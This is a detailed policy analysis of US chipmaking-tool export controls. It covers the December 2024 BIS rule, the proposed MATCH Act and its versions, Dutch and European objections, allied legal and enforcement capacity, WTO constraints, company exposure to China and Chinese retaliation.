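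Controls that stop at the border are also easy to avoid. After Japan tightened exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. The American toolmaker Applied Materials similarly shifted assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. In February 2026, it and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million to settle the resulting case, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

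Defenders can also argue that the exemptions return export decisions to any ally willing to take responsibility for them. The Dutch had already regained control over exports of mid-range scanners this way. An exempt government can weigh its own security and industrial interests, and its companies do not have to wait for US approval.

The reply works well for the September rule. Its exception gives allies easier access to controlled American goods, which the United States is entitled to withhold, so it is a reward in the ordinary sense. The December exemption mostly lifts an American claim to control the ally's own goods. Whether that counts as a reward depends on whether the claim was legitimate.

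The exemption is also insecure, because BIS can change the list of countries without consulting the public first, and the rule does not require the consent of the government concerned. Being on the list also does not protect a country's companies from the other direct product rules. In June 2026, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under a 2020 direct product rule over sensors and automotive software that its German subsidiaries had produced and supplied to Huawei. Germany's exemption for chipmaking tools did not apply to those products.

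BIS expected the whole December rule to add only 75 licence applications a year. The number may be low because the exemptions cover most of the trade, or because exporters would abandon sales they expected BIS to refuse. Either way, a small number of applications would not show that the rule had little effect on Korean or Taiwanese companies.

### What remains in force in late 2026

Both rules appear to remain in force. Miller Chevalier reviewed BIS's changes from January 2025 to mid-2026 and mentioned no repeal of either. BIS did stop enforcing another late Biden-era measure, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. BIS amended and clarified the December rule in January 2025 but kept its basic structure. In February 2026, BIS removed Cambodia from the group of embargoed countries, so a tool going there no longer meets the destination step of the test.

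The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still cites other countries' export controls as a reason to treat them better. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured country group, partly in recognition of its "commitment to implementing effective export controls" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This standard is looser than the one for the 2024 exemptions, which required a matching control list. A bill in Congress would be stricter and set allies a deadline.

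Two temporary general licences under the December rule expire on 31 December 2026. One lets companies from the United States and partner countries keep ordering less sensitive toolmaking parts from producers in China. The other lets foreign-owned plants in China assemble and test products containing high-bandwidth memory for customers elsewhere. Unless BIS extends these licences, companies that depend on them will need another exception or individual licences from January 2027.

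## The MATCH Act and the Dutch response

BIS exempted 33 countries from its December 2024 rule without requiring them to control the same chipmaking tools as the United States. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies that make the tools a few months to restrict the same sales as the United States. The Commerce Department would then have to impose US controls on exports from any ally that had not done so. On 9 December 2026 the act was reportedly part of the annual US defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

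### From a separate bill to the defence bill

Members of both chambers introduced versions of the act in April 2026, starting with H.R. 8170 in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), S. 4281, followed on 13 April. Its sponsors are the Republicans Pete Ricketts and James Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, drafted a replacement text for a House Foreign Affairs Committee meeting on 22 April. His text gave allies more time. The committee approved a version of the bill, and in June he proposed similar wording as an amendment to the House defence bill. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, backed the measure that month as a way to stop China developing its own advanced chips.

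The defence bill is a good vehicle because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By July, senators expected to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to their version (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December.

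On the evening of 8 December, negotiators released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg, reports that the text includes the MATCH Act. On the morning before the release, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) relayed a warning from Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the next year. His warning is probably now out of date.

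*Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 9 December, reported that a vote was expected as early as that week. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill the same day. Both chambers then had to pass it and the president had to sign it.

### What the original bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dated 27 March, makes two main demands of any friendly country that produces the covered tools or their components.

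One demand is that allies impose "countrywide controls" on chokepoint equipment, refusing all sales to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, whoever the buyer is. The equipment includes every tool that already needs a US licence for export to any of these countries, and all immersion DUV scanners, whatever their overlay. It also includes machines for etching at very low temperatures, depositing cobalt, and making the vertical connections in stacked memory. BIS and the State Department could add any tool that none of these countries makes in high volume at a quality close to the market leader's.

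The other demand is that allies refuse to let "all applicable items" go to a covered facility. The bill defines these items to include any foreign product with any controlled American content, and any product containing a chip presumably made with American technology. As under the December 2024 rule, a single chip would be enough, so even a German ventilation controller could count.

The covered facilities include any advanced-node factory in a target country. They also include any site owned now or in the past by SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. Even a joint research agreement with one of these companies can make a partner's factory a covered facility. Existing factories in China are generally exempt if their owners are headquartered elsewhere, which protects the large plants that South Korean chipmakers run there.

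Both demands extend to servicing. The bill defines servicing as any help with equipment, in person or remote, including installation, repair, training, software updates and advice on maintenance. Allies would have to require a licence for such work and refuse every application. The Netherlands would therefore have to forbid repairs inside China that its export order does not cover.

BIS and the State Department have 60 days after the MATCH Act becomes law to list the tools and factories, and must begin talks with allies immediately. After 150 days they must either certify to Congress that every supplier country has matched the American controls or name the countries that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps under its own law.

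### What the later versions changed

Baumgartner's April text already contained the longer deadline and the softer licensing policy (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The June proposal kept both (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Original House bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time to list tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days, in consultation with allies |
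| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on sales | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Policy on servicing | Licence required, then denial | Licence required |
| Companies whose sites are covered, besides advanced-node plants | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers and their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if US controls restricted them on 1 January 2026; Chinese toolmakers |

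If the president signed the act on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 19 May 2027 under the original bill and until 17 August under the June amendment. The full extensions would move these deadlines to 17 August and 16 October respectively.

The June amendment is less strict on servicing, though perhaps not by much. It drops the explicit policy of denial, but BIS and the State Department would have to certify every year that they and their allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". The phrase could refer to the presumption of denial that the preceding clause sets for exports, or it could mean only that the United States and its allies must treat servicing alike. The difference would matter to an ally that planned to approve most repairs.

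The amendment still covers older lithography machines. It refers to an American list entry for scanners but leaves out one of the entry's technical conditions, apparently the limit on overlay. The Dutch order covers only machines with an overlay of 2.40 nanometres or less, so the Netherlands would have to extend it to less precise immersion machines to match the amendment.

Many summaries confuse the versions of the bill. Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), a supporters' briefing from June, gives allies 150 days, although Baumgartner had proposed 240 in April. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a detailed analysis of the bill, also gives 150 days. It describes the controls as nearly permanent, but both the original and the June amendment expire after five years. Techkoll and ABC News do not give a deadline for the December text, so allied officials should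 plan for either 150 or 240 days.

### What happens when an ally misses the deadline

Under the June amendment, the Commerce Department would have to apply countrywide controls to chokepoint tools exported from each ally on the list. It would also have to prohibit exports of all applicable items from those allies to the covered factories, and require a licence for servicing there.

The department could use several legal methods. It could claim jurisdiction over the foreign machine, as the foreign direct product rule already does for some tools. It could also restrict the machine's American components, which would work even if a court or an ally rejected the claim over the finished machine. Or it could withdraw the exemptions that allies have in US regulations. The Netherlands and Japan would then lose their protection under the December 2024 rule.

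The amendment also points to General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to service or otherwise deal in goods they know to be involved in an export violation. BIS could use it to stop engineers from repairing a machine that had reached a factory illegally. BIS would have to write to the heads of the toolmakers concerned, setting out their obligations and the penalties. ChinaTalk expects the threats behind the letters to include fines, asset seizures and loss of access to American technology.

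The servicing clause may affect allies that have complied. The export restrictions apply to countries on the list, but the clause requires a licence for "all servicing" of applicable items at a covered factory, whoever does the work. Under that wording, if South Korea missed the deadline and the Netherlands met it, Dutch engineers would need a US licence too. The Commerce Department could then lift the requirement for the Netherlands, but the amendment does not oblige it to.

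An ally that later matched the US controls could have them removed. But BIS and the State Department would have to set up continuing monitoring and restore the controls within 60 days if they found the ally had materially weakened its own, including through "licensing administration policies or practices". They would therefore need to know how Dutch officials decide license applications, which the Netherlands does not publish. This goes further than requiring an ally to copy a list, because it would give the US government a standing reason to review the ally's individual security decisions.

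### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the act argue that American toolmakers have given up sales that their foreign competitors still make. The Vandenberg Coalition writes that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands, and that these need constant servicing by ASML. It exaggerates when it says that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell to China without the restrictions American ones face, since both governments have required licences for many tools since 2023. But the claim is fair for servicing, since, according to ChinaTalk, the American companies KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service tools at advanced Chinese plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may.

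Later versions of the act make fairness an explicit condition. BIS could not extend an ally's deadline if doing so would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The June amendment adds that nothing in it directs the government to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. This partly answers Wolf's complaint that allied companies could sell what American ones could not. But American companies would also lose sales, because the act extends US controls to every American-made chokepoint tool.

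The effect on China depends mainly on whether its factories can keep foreign machines running without the toolmakers' help. Toolmakers keep full-time engineers at customers' plants to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would stop working within a year without these engineers. But most of the engineers are Chinese and work for local offices or subcontractors. If ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew, Chinese factories could hire them at higher wages.

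Parts are harder to replace than engineers. A DUV scanner's light-source components wear out and need replacing, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. If ASML could no longer service the machine, their ability to supply parts would depend on how strictly governments enforced the rules. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might offer a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts for many tools.

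Opponents therefore warn that the act would push Chinese factories towards Chinese suppliers. This is most plausible for etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk judges that Chinese tools are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may be slower and in short supply. It is much less plausible for lithography, because China has no comparable scanner and a factory whose ASML machines failed might lose years of advanced production.

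China would probably have eventually replaced foreign tools with domestic ones even without the act, because it wanted its own toolmakers well before the bill. The act could still speed this up by guaranteeing those companies customers. The sponsors seem to accept this risk and try to reduce it by also cutting Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts. The case for a servicing ban is therefore strongest for scanners and their components, where the Netherlands also already has the most legal control.

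### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what can be exported from the Netherlands. In letters to the lower house in 2026, Sjoerdsma opposed the act's extraterritorial reach and argued that countries should be responsible for their own export controls, according to a reader's summary published with the ChinaTalk article.

By November the Dutch government was objecting more publicly. On 18 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that it had told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) described this as a formal rejection on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk. The bill could threaten up to $9 billion of ASML's sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and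 China over MATCH Act* (2026).

In early December Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" because of the rules and agreements already in place. He said he wanted to persuade the Americans to stop and to find "a common solution". Sjoerdsma flew to Washington from a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates for talks on 9 and 10 December.

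Jetten may have had the 2023 understanding in mind when he mentioned existing agreements. If the Netherlands has kept its promises, it can fairly complain that Washington is changing the deal. But ChinaTalk reports that members of Congress see the act as the result of allies failing to honour their commitments. Because the terms of the 2023 understanding are secret, outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

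The Dutch have also sought European support. Germany, France and three other member states joined them in opposing the act in November. In early December, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Jetten also said that Europe as a whole must be able to decide its own economic future.

Neither IO+ nor ABC News reports the Japanese government's position on the act, though IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as companies it could affect. Tokyo Electron has much to lose from a servicing ban. It may also be more likely than ASML to lose sales to Chinese toolmakers, because Chinese companies are further ahead in etching and deposition than in lithography.

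ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would do limited damage to alliances. It contrasts the act with a 1982 case, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is different because it follows years of talks and threatens the income of a few companies rather than Europe's energy supply.

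ChinaTalk also claims that the Dutch and the Japanese already implicitly accept extraterritorial US controls on chip technology, because they let the United States use those controls against smuggling in other countries. This argument is weak because a government can welcome help in catching smugglers without agreeing to let Washington forbid sales that the government itself has licensed. The Dutch have said plainly that they do not agree to this.

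### Whether allies could match in time

Each of the main allies could probably add the tools to a control list within 150 days. They would find it much harder to meet the demands about named factories and servicing.

| | More tools on the list | All goods to named factories | Repairs inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, by ministerial order | Only through EU sanctions | Parts and technical data, but not local labour |
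| Germany | Yes, by ordinance | Only through EU sanctions | No general power |
| Japan | Yes, by cabinet and ministerial order | Only with a link to weapons or an international peace effort | Perhaps for residents of Japan |
| South Korea | Probably, as part of multilateral cooperation | No general power | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Yes, under its own trade rules | Controlled goods only | No power |

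The recent record on control lists is encouraging. Japan took 114 days to go from a draft to binding controls in 2023, and 131 days from announcement to effect in 2025. South Korea planned to take 50 days in 2026. The first Dutch order took effect 70 days after the minister signed it, but 177 days after she announced the policy to parliament, so the political decision would have to come quickly. An update to the EU's common list would probably miss the original deadline, because the 2025 update took 176 days from the member states' commitments to the day the list applied.

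A policy of refusing exports to all of China would be harder to defend under these laws than a longer list. The Dutch could keep their country-neutral order and refuse Chinese applications, because the act accepts controls with "the same practical effect". However, both *Leifer* and Japan's trade law limit how far a restriction may go beyond its security purpose, and that purpose is harder to show for an old immersion scanner going to a plant that makes simple chips. The June wording helps because a presumption of denial that an applicant can rebut would be easier to defend in either country than a flat denial.

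Germany could also combine a neutral list with strict licensing. It would almost certainly count as a supplier country, because the act covers components and the June amendment includes optics and lasers among the components BIS must assess.

The demand about named factories is the hardest to meet. A government cannot list every product that contains a chip, so it would need an end-user control like the US Entity List. None of these allies has one that broad, though Taiwan, which has listed SMIC and Huawei, comes closest.

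South Korea's power to list more tools would depend on what the other allies did, because its law requires multilateral cooperation. If the Dutch, the Japanese and the Americans all adopted the same controls, the ministry could reasonably rely on their cooperation. If the others refused and South Korea acted alone to avoid an American penalty, its legal basis would be much weaker.

Servicing falls between these cases. The Netherlands could make many repairs impossible by refusing licences for parts and technical data, and Japan might restrict engineers who live in Japan. Neither approach would easily cover the Chinese employees and subcontractors who do most of the servicing. A government would probably need a new law, or a much broader interpretation of an existing one, to reach them.

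An extra 90 days would not be enough for most of this. South Korea's short 2024 amendment took effect 209 days after the National Assembly passed it. If another ally's law took as long to come into force, its legislature would have about a month to draft, debate and pass the bill, even under the longer deadline. An ally that wanted to cooperate fully could therefore still end up on the American list, unless BIS accepted strict licensing and control of parts as having the same practical effect.

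### What the EU could do in return

The EU has two laws designed to counter pressure from abroad. One, the blocking statute of 1996, forbids European companies from complying with listed foreign laws and lets them sue to recover losses those laws cause. The EU has used it against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the list unless the Parliament or the Council objected.

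ASML would then break EU law if it obeyed the American ban, but by defying the ban it could lose the American parts its scanners need, including light sources from its own subsidiary Cymer. The EU statute allows the Commission to let a company obey the ban if defying it would seriously harm the company, and ASML would have a strong claim. Blocking the law might therefore express Europe's objection without changing what ASML sells.

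The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 EU regulation, fits the case better. It applies when a foreign government restricts trade, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state adopt a particular measure. The MATCH Act would threaten controls on Dutch exports unless the Netherlands adopted its own, so the Dutch could argue that the act meets this definition almost exactly. Washington would answer that it is protecting its own security and regulating its own technology.

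If the EU found coercion and negotiations failed, it could respond with tariffs, limits on American services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. It could also restrict exports, and American chipmakers, too, depend on ASML's machines. A finding requires a qualified majority in the Council, normally at least 15 of the 27 member states, and five publicly supported the Dutch in November. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the Council has about eight weeks to decide. Together that is roughly 180 days, so the EU could miss the original deadline but reach a finding before the later one.

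## Why some allies have followed slowly

The sponsors of the MATCH Act expect allies to move faster when faced with a deadline and a threat. This pressure can work on a government that has the power to restrict chipmaking tools but would rather not use it, but it has much less effect on one that lacks the power or has too few officials to check what its companies ship. CSIS separates these cases by asking whether an ally has the authority (the legal tools), the capacity (the money, staff and technology) and the will to impose controls.

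### What each government can do

The table updates a March 2025 CSIS comparison of the allies' legal powers. It also includes China, which has been building its own export controls.

| | Items beyond the regimes | Named companies | End uses | Services | Can single out one country | Reaches sales between other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Entity List | Weapons; advanced-node chips | Weapons; advanced-node chips | Yes | Yes |
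| European Union | Since 2025, if all members accept | Sanctions only | Weapons, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Weapons, some military uses | Sanctions only | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | EU sanctions only | Same as EU | Same as EU | Disputed; not used | No |
| Germany | Yes | EU sanctions only | Same as EU | Same as EU | Disputed; not used | No |
| Japan | Yes | Links to weapons, or help to Russia | Weapons; wider military checks since October 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; perhaps more | Partly, through stricter licensing procedures | No |
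| South Korea | Since August 2024, alongside other countries | UN sanctions only | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Only for unlisted goods with a weapons risk | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Own list, with Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | None | Yes, for 12 categories of tools | No |
| China | Yes | Control List | Anything that endangers "national security or national interests" | Same as end uses | Yes | Yes |

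Every ally can control at least some items that the multilateral regimes have not listed. None claims the power to license sales between two other countries, as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. Their powers over companies, end uses and services mostly depend on a link to weapons, sanctions or the war in Ukraine.

None of the changes since March 2025 seems to have needed a new statute. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to an existing list, the EU adopted a broader reading of an existing rule, and Japan widened its military checks without rewriting its 1949 Act.

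China now has a more complete set of powers than any of these allies. According to CSIS, China has passed at least five laws on economic security tools since 2020. A regulation announced in September 2024 lets it control foreign goods made with Chinese technology. China created these powers within a few years because it wanted them, which suggests that the allies lack them partly because they have had little desire for them. The comparison is not quite fair, though, since China's leaders do not need to win over opposition parties or satisfy a European court.

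### Powers that governments thought they lacked

CSIS finds that the allies have much narrower export control powers than the United States, but also that they have "most or all of the legal authorities they would need" to tighten their restrictions. Both can be true only if governments can stretch their existing powers, as BIS did in 2022 to control services for advanced chip factories.

CSIS's best evidence for this comes from allied officials, who admitted to its researchers that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, their governments used existing powers to impose restrictions they had previously thought would require new statutes.

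The officials are anonymous, and CSIS does not name their countries or the powers they used. Russia was also an easier case because the invasion had made the military danger obvious. A court would more readily link a machine tool to a missile factory during a war than link a scanner to the military when the buyer makes chips for phones. The admission shows that a government that claims to lack authority may simply not have tried to act, but any particular chip control could still fail a legal challenge.

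The timing of the controls is a better test, and it suggests that missing legal authority was not the main obstacle. Governments that had the authority still waited to act. South Korea gained it in August 2024 but proposed matching tool controls only in July 2026. Japan and the Netherlands already had the necessary powers in October 2022 but announced their controls only after talks with Washington.

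The law does explain which controls the allies adopted. They listed machines, which the law made easy, and mostly did not restrict repair work or named companies. CSIS seems too confident in calling the lack of European controls on services for advanced chip factories "a political choice". It argues that the EU already controls services connected with weapons of mass destruction and could interpret that link as broadly as BIS does. But under *Leifer*, courts must read the security exception narrowly, and a ban on repairing machines that make ordinary commercial chips would invite a legal challenge.

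The lack of legal authority is clearer for controls on sales between other countries. CSIS recommends that allies create their own versions of the foreign direct product rule, passing new laws if necessary. But governments must first want such a rule, and the Dutch object to the American one on principle.

### Whether world trade rules stand in the way

World trade law gives China an argument against the controls. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, bans most export restrictions other than taxes. In 1988 a GATT panel applied this ban to chips, ruling for the European Economic Community against Japan, whose government had been monitoring the prices of chip exports and delaying licences. Article I requires a country to treat its trade with all members equally, so a licence requirement for China alone is harder to defend than one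 for every destination.

The allies would rely on the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. The relevant ones are trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and a war or other emergency in international relations.

The United States and World Trade Organization (WTO) panels disagree about how much freedom those words give. The United States has long argued that each country judges its own security needs. But in a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian transit trade, a WTO panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. In December 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they did not think the situation was grave enough.

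The Netherlands or Japan could argue that advanced chips indirectly supply the Chinese armed forces, which is close to the reason each gave for its controls. The argument is fairly good for tools that make the most advanced chips, but weak for an old scanner in a factory that makes car chips.

China filed a WTO complaint against the American controls in December 2022. The United States can block a ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since 2019. The EU and Japan cannot easily do the same in a dispute with China, because all three have joined a substitute appeal system. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore take a somewhat greater legal risk than the American government when they adopt the same controls.

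This risk may help explain why both governments insist that their rules are country-neutral. It does not explain delay well, because neither government waited for a ruling before acting. Losing a WTO case also normally requires a government to change only its future conduct, so it could adopt a control and defend it for years.

### Budgets and enforcement

BIS received $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, which according to CSIS was almost twice what Germany planned to spend the following year on BAFA, its export control office. The American economy is about six times the size of Germany's, so this example hardly supports CSIS's conclusion that American spending "dwarfs" that of the allies. But BAFA also administers energy subsidies, so its whole budget may overstate what Germany spends on export controls.

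An agency's spending is also a poor guide to whether it can handle its work. BIS's licensing workload has roughly doubled since 2012, while its budget for that work has stayed about flat after inflation. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, answered "an emphatic no" when asked whether its data tools were good enough. Its staff were using systems from 2006 and 2008.

CSIS describes the allies' agencies but does not compare their staff sizes. In Japan, three METI divisions share policymaking, licensing and company inspections. South Korea divides controls between its trade ministry, a defence procurement agency and a nuclear regulator. The European Commission does not process licence applications or prosecute violators, so the effectiveness of any EU control depends on 27 national authorities.

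Licensing lithography machines takes few officials. The Dutch government expected only about 20 applications a year under its first order, so a shortage of staff cannot explain much of the delay in listing major tools.

Limited enforcement capacity is a more convincing reason for avoiding the broader American-style controls, since governments may be reluctant to adopt rules they know they cannot police. To enforce a ban on sales to a named company, officials have to find out who owns the buyer and where the goods go next. An end-use control on advanced chip factories would also cover thousands of ordinary products, from suppliers that may never have applied for a licence.

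Some allies have focused on issuing permits faster. Germany's export control agency, BAFA, introduced its third package of simplified procedures in March 2024 and a fourth in January 2025. In South Korea, some permits for chip equipment took more than two months in September 2026, probably because officials either lacked staff or were reluctant to approve them. Exporters can't tell which from the delay alone.

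The United States has not always set a good example, because its own enforcement has been uneven. In November 2024 BIS fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipments to a company on the Entity List, about 3 per cent of their value. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for evading sanctions and export controls. BIS has since imposed much larger penalties, including the settlement with Applied Materials a year later.

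### What the companies would lose

The most obvious reason for reluctance is money. The figures below are the best available for the companies and industries that matter most, though they measure different things.

| Seller | What the figure measures | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Machine sales, 2024 | 41% |
| ASML | Machine sales, 2025 | 33% |
| ASML | All sales, 2026 (company estimate) | About 20% |
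| Japanese toolmakers | Tool sales, January to September 2024 | About 50% |
| Tokyo Electron | All sales, year to March 2026 | 34.1% |
| South Korean chipmakers | Chip exports, 2022 | About 60% |

China's falling share of ASML's sales makes the company's Chinese business look less important than it is. The 2025 share, from Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, covers only machines. ASML's *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* puts total machine sales that year at €24.5 billion, so China bought about €8.1 billion worth. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 ASML expected total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion for the year. China's fifth of that would be €8.6 billion to €9 billion, including servicing. Chinese purchases of machines have therefore probably fallen a little, but most of the drop in share comes from sales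 growth elsewhere.

ASML warned in October 2025 that its sales in China would "decline significantly" in 2026, according to *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). But a year later it expected Chinese demand to stay strong into 2027 and beyond, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

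The AI boom should have made these losses somewhat easier to bear. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had a record third quarter in 2026, with sales of €11.7 billion, and that customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need. A company that cannot make enough machines for everyone can sell some of those it withholds from China to other buyers. ASML can do this only in part, because AI chipmakers mostly want EUV machines and Chinese factories buy the older DUV type.

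Tokyo Electron depends more on China. It earned ¥626 billion from parts, maintenance and modifications worldwide in the year to March 2026, so a ban on servicing Chinese factories could hurt it, as could a ban on sales. But its finance director expected tools for advanced chips to rise to nearly 40 per cent of sales and make up for the decline in China, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026* (2025).

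South Korea's exposure is different because its companies mainly sell chips to China. These sales were worth about $66 billion in 2022, though that figure includes sales to companies such as Apple that assemble their products there. The figure is also old, and the United States overtook China as South Korea's largest export market in 2023. Samsung and SK Hynix also invested more than $20 billion in factories in Xi'an and Dalian in 2020 and 2021. A Korean control on etching machines would not directly restrict any of this business, but Seoul worries that China might retaliate against it.

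Lost tool sales alone cannot explain which allies moved slowly. The Netherlands and Japan had the most tool revenue at stake and acted before Germany and South Korea. Washington probably pressed them hardest because they made the machines it most wanted to keep out of China. The Dutch government's opposition to the MATCH Act also became more public during ASML's record year, despite the company's growth outside China.

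### Chinese threats and retaliation

China has threatened each of these governments, or their companies, more often than it has punished them. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned of consequences in 2023. CSIS cites a September 2024 Bloomberg report that China had warned Japan over possible new chip curbs. When Japan announced further controls in January 2025, China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". It made a similar threat over the MATCH Act in April 2026.

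In July 2023, three days after the Dutch gazette published the first order, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The requirement covered every destination, as did the Dutch controls on tools. Of China's measures, this one looks most like a direct reply to the allied controls, but it also fitted China's wider dispute with the United States, so nobody can say how much of it was aimed at the Netherlands or Japan.

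China reserved its most severe measures for the United States. In December 2024, the day after BIS published its new rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That week it also opened a competition investigation into Nvidia. China imposed sanctions on American defence companies too, but these were at least partly a response to arms sales to Taiwan, so they are weaker evidence of how China retaliates against chip controls.

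Two episodes in 2025 hurt allied industry, but neither was a response to allied tool controls. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, Beijing stopped exports of the company's chips from China. Free Malaysia Today reported that Beijing agreed to resume them in late October, after talks between Presidents Xi and Trump. During its trade conflict with Washington, China also imposed worldwide restrictions on rare earths, metals that ASML needs for its machines. The Edge Singapore reported that ASML was preparing for disruption.

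CSIS names fear of Chinese retaliation as one reason for South Korea's caution about export controls. South Korean officials remember that China restricted tour groups and put pressure on Korean businesses in China after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system. That dispute was not about chips, but it showed how China could punish South Korea for a security decision made with the United States.

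The fear of retaliation may be justified even though there have been few direct reprisals, because threats that work do not need to be carried out. If Germany held back over Zeiss partly because it feared Beijing's reaction, there would be no German control and no retaliation to count. The records also cannot show how much the allies softened their controls, for example by avoiding any mention of China.

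The risk to companies may be growing. According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML stopped servicing a Chinese customer's scanner because of American law, China could penalise it. If the Dutch government refused a licence, ASML might be in a slightly better position, because it could say its own government had left it no choice. It is unclear whether Chinese officials would accept that distinction.

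### Doubts about the American case

Former US officials quoted by CSIS say that allied governments "do not see the national or common security justification" for the China-specific controls. This is an American account of allied views, but the policies of several allies support it. Germany long believed in *Wandel durch Handel*, the idea that trade would gradually change authoritarian states, and gave it up only after Russia invaded Ukraine.

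At least part of the Dutch government accepted the military argument, though it is hard to separate that judgement from the wish to satisfy an ally. In 2019 the Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence to persuade them to stop the sale of an EUV machine. An internal Dutch defence ministry memo from October 2020 concluded that continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO member would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo also noted that the Netherlands' most important security partner had made "an emphatic appeal".

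Allied governments also worry about China in ways that do not lead directly to American-style controls. The Dutch intelligence service said in 2023 that China was the greatest threat to the country's economic security, and in 2024 its German counterpart called China the biggest threat for economic and scientific espionage. These concerns give a government good reason to screen investors and protect trade secrets, but it could still doubt that it should refuse to sell a scanner to a Chinese company that makes chips for washing machines.

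Changes in American policy have made these doubts easier to defend. In October 2022, Washington's rules treated advanced AI chips as too dangerous to sell to anyone in China. Washington later allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips there in return for a quarter of the proceeds, IO+ reports. In November 2026, Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, criticised Washington for wanting its allies to restrict more while still letting some advanced AI chips go to China. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to a Dutch news agency quoted in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article written for Chinese state media.

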